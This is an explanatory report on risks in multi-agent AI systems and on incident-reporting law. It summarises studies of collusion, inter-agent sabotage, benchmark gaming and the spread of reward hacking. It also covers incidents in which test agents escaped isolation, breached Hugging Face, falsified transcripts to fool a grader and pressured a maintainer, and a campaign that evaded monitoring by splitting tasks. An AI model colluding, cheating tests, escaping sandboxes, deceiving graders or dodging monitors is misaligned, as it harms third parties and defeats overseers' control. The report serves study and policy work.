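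Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, got less consistent results from three sellers who could message each other over ten rounds. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices climbed or stayed at $15 or more when costs were $10. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the sellers were also told to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they were given a patient, reward-seeking persona as well. Even the largest difference, between none and three, would arise by chance about one time in six. The study supports the finding that collusion can occur without instructions to collude, but it provides little evidence about which instructions encourage it.

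Training can also affect how agents compete. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Developers can therefore reduce collusion by changing how they train models, although a model with less training against hostile agents might be easier for those agents to exploit.

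### Lies and private facts

Agents that work from each other's reports need to notice when a report is false. Anthropic tested this with a listening agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the listener could identify the liar by comparing them, but nobody had warned it that a scout might lie. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

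In a second test, agents had to believe an agent who disagreed with everyone else. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Suppose all four know that the first candidate has better qualifications, but only one knows that she falsified them. The group will choose correctly only if that agent mentions this and the others give it enough weight.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running other models did so in 17 to 36%, which is worse than a coin toss, because the facts known to every agent pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. When the evidence fits into one context, a developer can therefore avoid most of this problem by giving it all to one agent.

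Telling agents to be more or less trusting would help with one of these tests and hurt with the other. People have institutions that help them decide whom to believe, such as courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Anthropic points out that agents have no equivalent yet.

Huang and colleagues had ten agents judge a false news story and a summary agent give the final verdict. Seven agents relied on popular sources and three checked specialist ones. The summary agent wrongly called the story true in six of ten runs, which the paper presents as conformity to the majority. But in four of those six runs, more agents had judged the story fake than true. The well-known sources and high view counts may have persuaded the summary agent instead.

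In another of their experiments, which had a much clearer result, five agents worked in sequence on a treatment plan for a patient. The second recommended the correct plan, and the third, playing a senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. When the last two agents had no information about the doctor's standing, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When they were told that the doctor was highly experienced, it was wrong in all ten, even though they were also told that authorities can be wrong. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but a developer could prevent this particular error by leaving the doctor's experience out of the instructions.

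An agent's role also affected whether it asked for clarification. GPT-4o always did so when it received ambiguous requests directly. But as the first agent in a team that booked travel or placed trades, it never asked in 12 trials and instead passed instructions to the next agents. A test of the model alone would have missed this problem. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

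### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also created a conflict on purpose. It told three copies of a model to translate the same program into three programming languages, and none of them knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them deliberately. The agents began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own.

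Anthropic did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours. One agent could win by force, locking the others out, all but one could give up, or all three could agree to a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, undid what they had done to each other and asked for a person to step in.

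Agents that end in a truce may have behaved badly before it. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then undid the lockout and made peace. On a company's live system, customers could have lost service during the lockout. More capable models can also use force faster if they decide to.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their three versions and keep the best. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losing agents then accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. This ended the conflict, but two of the three users did not get what they asked for.

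The experiment guaranteed a conflict and gave the agents enough access to lock each other out, so it cannot show how often such conflicts happen, though Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use. Separate permissions would have kept the three agents from doing much harm even while they were in conflict, much as separate copies of the code helped in the Bun rewrite.

### How cheating spreads

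*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on cheating in teams of coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents were told not to get around tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

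Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the only model used in the first 14 experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty record and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
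| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid argues that accepting a cheat works like permitting it. The best evidence comes from experiments that showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label, so only the label could explain the difference in their behavior. But agents also copied rejected cheats, perhaps because they learned from the record how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. They may also have taken the accepted label as a sign that the system's owner cared more about passing tests than about the written rule.

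Vaid wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment before running it, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The total of 20,111 agents is somewhat inflated, because an agent that worked for three rounds counts three times. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

One experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater, and no work carried a label. In the first round after the cheat appeared, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

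Copying may not explain that whole gap. If some problems tempted agents more than others, neighbours working on a tempting problem would often cheat together even without influencing each other. In another of the experiments, seeing honest teammates fail also raised cheating, from 0% to 14%.

Agents did not always keep cheating on new problems. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat continued to a new problem in the same conversation with an empty record, and 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with cheating rates of 39% and 32%.

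Early warnings helped too. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, the number of cheaters fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, one warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 to 12 out of 80, and a second cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before any code is accepted.

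### Which models copy cheats

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every OpenAI model in the experiments cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated on coding tests, then gave the small models' code to other models as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheating in up to 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in up to 77%, Claude Opus 5 in up to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%.

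The two studies tested different types of cheating. The kind that spread most in Hu and colleagues' study looked like an ordinary settings file for tests, so some agents may have copied it without recognising it as cheating. With a more obvious cheat, Opus 4.7's rate never exceeded 19%. A low rate may also mean that a model didn't understand the cheat, which probably explains the results for some of the weaker models. Neither study supports a general ranking of companies.

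Hu and colleagues also analysed when cheating grows along a chain of agents that learn from each other's accepted work. Suppose agents never cheat without an example and cheats are still rare. Their share of the accepted work is then multiplied at each step by roughly:

R = k × θ / u

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats after seeing exactly one cheat, and u is its chance of passing when none of the examples are cheats. If k is 5 and θ is 5%, R is about 0.3 on an easy task that agents pass 80% of the time, so cheating dies out. On a hard task with a 20% pass rate, R is 1.25 and cheating spreads. The experiments fit this pattern. Honest solutions diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks cheating sometimes continued long after the original cheater had left.

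Fewer cheats got through when the coder or a separate agent reviewed the code, but the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Ideas that pass from agent to agent

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would also pass on ideas that, unlike cheats, had nothing to do with their work. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers instructed one of them to promote a cause such as whale welfare or the dominance of AI over people. They had used another model to refine the message over many rounds so that it would spread well.

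Harmful ideas generally spread less than benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted the idea of AI dominance, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted it. Newer and more capable models did not always resist better. In a second setting, agents met in pairs and the message asked them to carry out an action. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible there as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

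If an agent passes an idea on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea grows when each convert meets more than 1/p new agents, or more than two if p is 50%. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions cut p almost to zero, even after the researchers tried to find messages that would overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded others to give the idea up. Agents busy with a task also passed ideas on less, mostly because they forgot to. The same methods failed to produce an idea that spread in a simulated social network for agents, where posts on other subjects diluted the message and the agents were more suspicious.

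Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to imitate the ideas that would emerge and spread in real groups. The warning also worked because it described the threat in advance. All of Vaid's agents had a written rule against cheating, but most broke it after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. A warning may be less effective against cheating because cheating gets an agent's code past the test, while promoting whale welfare gains the agent nothing.

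### Organisations that act less ethically than one agent

Teams may also behave worse because no single agent considers the whole job. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks. In ten, an AI consultancy wrote a business plan for a problem that a real company had allegedly tried to solve illegally, such as raising a bank's profits from loans. In the other two, a software team built a system to recommend news or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

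Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better than single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude less closely. People rated 74 of the business plans for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing where the plans came from. Teams averaged 0.38 and single agents 0.72. Single agents also refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap.

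In the consultancy, agents with narrow jobs such as making financial projections did not consider ethics. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, reviewers often approved work after running the existing tests, without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Opus 4.5. The table gives the ethics scores of teams minus those of single agents, so a negative number means that teams did worse.

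| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |

With a better model, the ethical gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared on two kinds of task, and so did the teams' advantage on business goals. On the third kind, teams and single agents improved equally, so the gap remained. The researchers had chosen tasks in which ethics and business success conflict. The news task, for example, was designed so that misinformation attracted more views. A team that explored more ways to increase views was therefore likely to find the unethical ones.

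The gap did not appear consistently in GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and teams running GPT-5-mini had trouble even sending emails in the right format. The results are good evidence that a team can behave worse than its model does alone, but not that teams usually do.

### Newer models and real workplaces

Newer Claude models have tended to be better at spotting lies, pooling private facts and ending conflicts. The improvement was sometimes sudden, since only Mythos 5 did well at pooling facts. The tests by Hu and colleagues show no such trend for cheating. Opus 5 copied cheating much less than Opus 4.7, but the older Sonnet 4.6 copied it least, in at most 4% of its submissions.

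Newer OpenAI models do not consistently cheat less either. In Vaid's experiments, when agents could see one accepted cheat, 86% of those running the older GPT-4.1 cheated, compared with 58% for the newer gpt-5.6-terra and 96% for the newer gpt-5.6-luna. Differences in training may matter more than a model's age or general ability.

None of these experiments tests whether newer models are less likely than older ones to make identical choices or collude on prices. There is no strong reason to expect that improving the models will solve these problems on its own. Copies of a better model could still make identical choices, and a seller that understands its market better may recognize the benefits of collusion sooner.

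Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to act less alike than those in the experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. Most companies still run their agents separately, which gives cheating and bad ideas fewer opportunities to spread. The experiments apply most directly to large teams of coding agents, which often consist of copies of one model and share a code repository much like Vaid's record.

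On the other hand, real systems run for longer than these experiments, and an error can stay in a shared memory for months. Mistakes may also be harder to recognise in real systems. Vaid could identify cheating because he knew which test was faulty, but a company may not know that its test is wrong.

Developers could learn more by testing groups of agents before they release a model, but few publish such results. The Cooperative AI Foundation found only two examples in system cards, the reports companies publish about new models: some basic tests of teamwork for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena. It also reports that OpenAI agents in a real cyberattack in 2026 cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. That resembles the copying in Vaid's experiments, but the OpenAI agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat when they found each other's messages. It is therefore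 hard to tell how much their peers influenced them.

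## Incidents involving several agents or organisations

Several AI agents took part in hacking or attempted hacking in three recent incidents, including the attack in which OpenAI's agents cited their peers. In two of the incidents, the agents were being tested with some of their usual safeguards switched off. In the third, a hacking group used Claude agents for espionage. The incidents show that groups of agents can do serious harm in the real world and that the organisations involved may have no clear duty to report it, but they are poor evidence of how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

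### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer.

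OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but some got around both restrictions and exchanged messages on a shared server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most did not take part.

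Many of those that did had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the hidden answers by cheating, but they believed a grader would also check how they had found them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were found, so the attack gained them nothing.

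The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also used other people's accounts on four other services.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
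| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared server, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

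Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI made the connection, The Decoder reports. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI says the leaders of its response in early July did not understand the significance of the message board, and concedes that early signals could have triggered a faster response.

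Almost all the evidence on how OpenAI handled those signals comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts. They analysed these largely with AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They had agreed not to examine the company's own investigation, and the period they covered did not include the events of May.

### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a second incident on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

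In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also made it appear that the agent could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because agents with adequate instructions sometimes went beyond their limits too.

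The actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, before publishing its report.

Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). These percentages are calculated as if each run were a separate trial, but the runs affected each other. One agent left public offers of help and details of accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Unauthorised actions in a single run may therefore have led to more in several others.

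### The espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on organisations. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the group had Claude divide the campaign into small tasks and gave these to Claude subagents. Each task looked harmless alone, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise that together they formed a spying campaign. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign in September 2025. It said the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic also said it had banned the accounts and informed victims and the authorities.

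Here, people chose the goal and the victims, and the agents did what they were told. The table compares the three cases.

| | Hugging Face attack | AISI tests | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose model | OpenAI's | Mostly Anthropic's | Anthropic's |
| Who ran the agents | OpenAI | AISI | The hacking group |
| Setting | Internal test, meant to be isolated | Government test with internet access | Real attack |
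| Who was harmed | Hugging Face and a few account holders elsewhere | Nobody, as far as AISI could find | The organisations the group broke into |
| Who noticed the attack | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |

In two of the three cases, the model's developer was not running the agents. A reporting duty that applies only to developers could miss such cases, or depend on someone else informing the developer.

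### Reporting rules in the United States

OpenAI may have had no duty under US state law to report the attack. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four types of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

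Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met them all. A California emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Stronger evidence of deception came two weeks later. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsification was meant to fool the test's grader, which OpenAI ran, so a lawyer could argue that the agents were deceiving their developer. The condition about catastrophe would still be open to dispute.

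California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. The findings about falsified records became public 37 days after OpenAI connected the attack with its tests. Arnold and Llerena object that such laws don't require a company to report until it knows the answers that the report is supposed to help find.

State officials have other ways to get information. California's attorney general is investigating the attack. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

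AISI is a tester, so these state laws would not require it to report anything. Its report mentions no rules that the agents broke other than GitHub's terms of service.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered them insufficient. The questions cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

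The inquiry into Anthropic concerns a Claude model that reached the internet during another test and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. This incident is separate from AISI's.

By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers and could open cases in December or January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the EU.

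The main legal dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for research. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the Act probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and its duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on the market. Companies run their most demanding tests before release, so the most dangerous incidents could regularly fall outside the rules. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators also examine accidents on test flights.

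People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI's case for the exemption is also weaker because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, copied private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards, which it did not sell.

OpenAI has reported another incident to the EU, in which its agents took over an abandoned German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed the report but would not say when it arrived. The date matters because the incident happened in the spring, and the Act requires companies to report "without undue delay".

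### Did the group make the agents less safe?

William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation concludes from the three incidents that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. A group may have dangerous abilities that none of its members has, and a monitor that checks agents one at a time may miss what they are doing together.

The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for this. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Agents also influenced each other's decisions. One stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it thought this was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead.

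In early May, before any message board existed, a single agent with an impossible task tried to get around its internet restriction. Agents that found the later board were usually already trying to cheat. Some agents read the messages and refused to join in. Most of the activity in AISI's tests came from one agent, so that kind of behaviour did not require a group either.

The espionage campaign is evidence that monitoring can fail when an attacker divides up the work. It does not show that agents corrupt each other, since an attacker could send the same tasks to a single agent in separate sessions.

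OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. It later found that using ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. A hundredfold cut might still not be enough at this scale. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, seven of the 700 would have remained, and it took only one agent to start the main message board.

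OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company improved its monitoring with knowledge of this attack, so the system might do less well on a new kind of incident. Küsters adds that spotting bad behaviour in one transcript is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions. Staff also have to act on an alarm, and in June OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue.

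### What incident reports would need to record

Three incidents cannot show how often agents behave this way. Nobody knows how many similar tests ended without trouble, or how many incidents went unnoticed or unreported. AISI does give the total number of runs, but its figure of ten in 122 applies only to unusually permissive tests.

Counting entries in a public database would not solve this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with at least three entries for the Hugging Face attack. The second, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), names the system as ChatGPT in an AI-generated explanation, although an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

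Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report should answer, including how the company detected the incident, which safeguards were missing and whether there had been earlier warnings. Reports on incidents involving several agents or organisations would also need some of the details in this table.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Each model and version, and whether it was on the market | The answer may decide whether the EU's reporting duty applies |
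| Who supplied the model, who ran the agents and who controlled the test | AISI ran the agents, but Anthropic made the main model |
| Tools, internet access and missing safeguards | An agent that breaks out of isolation differs from one that misuses access it was given |
| The task, and whether an agent could solve it within the rules | Impossible tasks contributed to both testing incidents |
| The number of agents and runs, including those without trouble | Without a total, nobody can calculate a rate |
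| How agents communicated, and whether anyone had intended them to | Runs that affect each other are not separate trials |
| Dates of the first sign, the first alert, containment and each notification | OpenAI had its first sign about eight weeks before it acted on the whole problem |
| Everyone affected, and in which country | This helps authorities decide who should investigate |

Each incident would also need one reference number that every organisation uses. Hugging Face and OpenAI first investigated separately and realised they were looking at the same attack only when they compared stolen credentials and other traces.

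Companies would also have to update their reports, because a database that kept only the first report of an incident could record the wrong motive. In July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but in August Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents seemed to want information about the grading.

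## How existing laws treat systems made of many parts

When a system of agents causes a loss, several companies may have supplied parts of the system. The EU's AI Act sets duties for the companies that provide models and systems, some US states regulate the developers of the largest models, and ordinary contract law decides who pays for a bad deal. Together, these laws cover nearly every company involved. But the company that used the system will often bear the loss, either because its suppliers broke no specific duty or because it cannot prove which of them was at fault.

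### A flour purchase that goes wrong

Suppose a Dutch bakery chain uses an agent to buy flour. The agent runs on one company's model and a second company's orchestrator, and it gets market prices from a third company's tool server. The bakery lets the agent sign contracts worth up to €350,000 without approval.

One morning the price server has no fresh data, so it returns an old figure of €650 a tonne, marked "estimate". The true price is €400. A subagent reports "market price €650" to the lead agent and leaves out the label. The lead agent doesn't check this against the bakery's records, which show a purchase at €400 a month earlier. It mentions the €650 to a mill's sales agent, which offers 500 tonnes at €640, and the lead agent accepts. The bakery now owes €320,000 for flour worth €200,000.

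Any of the four companies on the buying side could have prevented the €120,000 loss. The price company could have returned an error, the orchestrator company could have made sure warnings reached the lead agent, the model company could have trained its model to question odd prices, and the bakery could have set a lower limit.

### Rules for models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and AI systems. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent counts as a system. When a company builds an agent on another company's model, the Act therefore regulates both the model and the agent, often with a different company responsible for each.

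The provider of a general-purpose model has to give technical information to the companies that build on it. It has further duties if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training an orchestrator with 7 billion parameters, the size of the Conductor, on the same amount of data would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, or a sixteenth of the threshold.

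The calculation leaves out tools, partner models and computation at run time, so a thousand copies of a model working as a team count no more than one copy. But the European Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk, and its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for that designation.

Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce those risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, signed by 24 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives the details. Signatories must address four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). They must also test how a model behaves with tools and scaffolds. The Code lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems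 among the possible sources of risk.

So the model rules already cover more than a model answering prompts on its own. But they don't help the bakery, because overpaying for flour falls outside all four subjects. The model company could follow the whole Code and still supply a model that accepts bad prices.

### Is the purchasing agent high-risk?

The rules for systems depend mainly on intended use. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for use in one of eight listed areas, including education, employment and the justice system. Providers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, make them suitably accurate and design them for human oversight.

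Those duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late.

Buying flour is not on the list of high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues class an agent that handles invoices and payments as high-risk only if it judges creditworthiness. The bakery's agent might count as high-risk if it also decided which self-employed farmers could get a loan.

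The orchestrator could still be high-risk because of how its provider markets it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed for many contexts counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes those uses. A company that sells "an agent for every office task" could therefore have the duties that apply to high-risk systems, even when its customer uses the agent only to buy flour.

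*Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the draft also treats connected AI systems as a single system when each one's output influences decisions. The bakery's price-checking subagent and lead agent would then share a classification, so a provider could not avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk job into harmless-looking pieces for different agents.

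The mill's agent would probably remain a separate system, since it has a different provider and works for the other side. The draft therefore helps more with agent teams than with agent networks. The draft is also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### When a customer becomes a provider

According to the same draft, a customer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. If the bakery used its purchasing agent this way, it might have to produce the technical documentation for a system it did not design.

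Once the high-risk duties apply, the original provider will have to help in such cases. Under the July amendment, this includes handing over documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. But the provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious providers will put that in their terms.

From the same dates, the provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and tools about the information and access it needs. The European Union has added this to the duties that carry fines, though it exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools. Gardhouse and colleagues consider tool suppliers perhaps the hardest part of what they call the "many-hands problem", because these companies are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. For an ordinary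 purchasing agent, even the written agreement is optional, so the price company may have no duties under the Act.

The Act's transparency rules are no more useful here. They apply to agents that deal with people or generate content for them, so the mill does not have to tell another company's agent that its own negotiator is a machine.

### What human oversight would have changed

A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign competent people to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the deployer has no clear duty to implement all of the provider's oversight measures. They doubt that the deployer's duty to follow the instructions for use covers complicated arrangements for monitoring agents.

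The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for.

Even if the flour agent had been high-risk, a stop button would not have prevented the loss. Two agents can agree on a price in seconds, and stopping one of them afterwards does not cancel the contract. A compulsory approval step might have worked, since a professional flour buyer would notice a 60% rise in a month. But Claude Code's users approve the great majority of permission requests, so a buyer who had to confirm every order might approve this one too. Asking for approval only when a price is far from the last one paid would probably catch more mistakes.

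### Who supervises the companies

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), its main powers are to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have so far consisted of requests for information.

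Who supervises a system depends partly on who made its model. If one company or group made both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office normally supervises the system's provider. Otherwise a national authority does. In the flour case, the AI Office would supervise the model company, and national authorities would supervise the orchestrator company, the bakery and the mill. If the bakery had bought the model and orchestrator from one supplier that made both, the AI Office would supervise that supplier but still not the bakery.

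An investigator tracing the word "estimate" from the price server to the signed contract would therefore need information from several companies and perhaps several authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office could at least collect what the authorities already know. The office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which promote AI instead of regulating it.

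### Agents that change after approval

Gardhouse and colleagues mainly object that the Act attaches duties to a model or system, on the assumption that its risks can be assessed at a fixed time. An agent's risks depend heavily on its tools and permissions. The bakery could double its agent's spending limit or add a payment tool in an afternoon, without changing the model or the stated purpose. The agent could then do far more damage, but its classification would stay the same.

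Purpose can also be hard to determine. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40%. The study dates from March 2023, before the EU had agreed on the final text, so the share may be lower now, especially with the new draft guidelines. Some cases remain hard, such as Gardhouse and colleagues' example of an agent that analyses leases and might, during a lawsuit, end up doing something like evaluating evidence for a judge.

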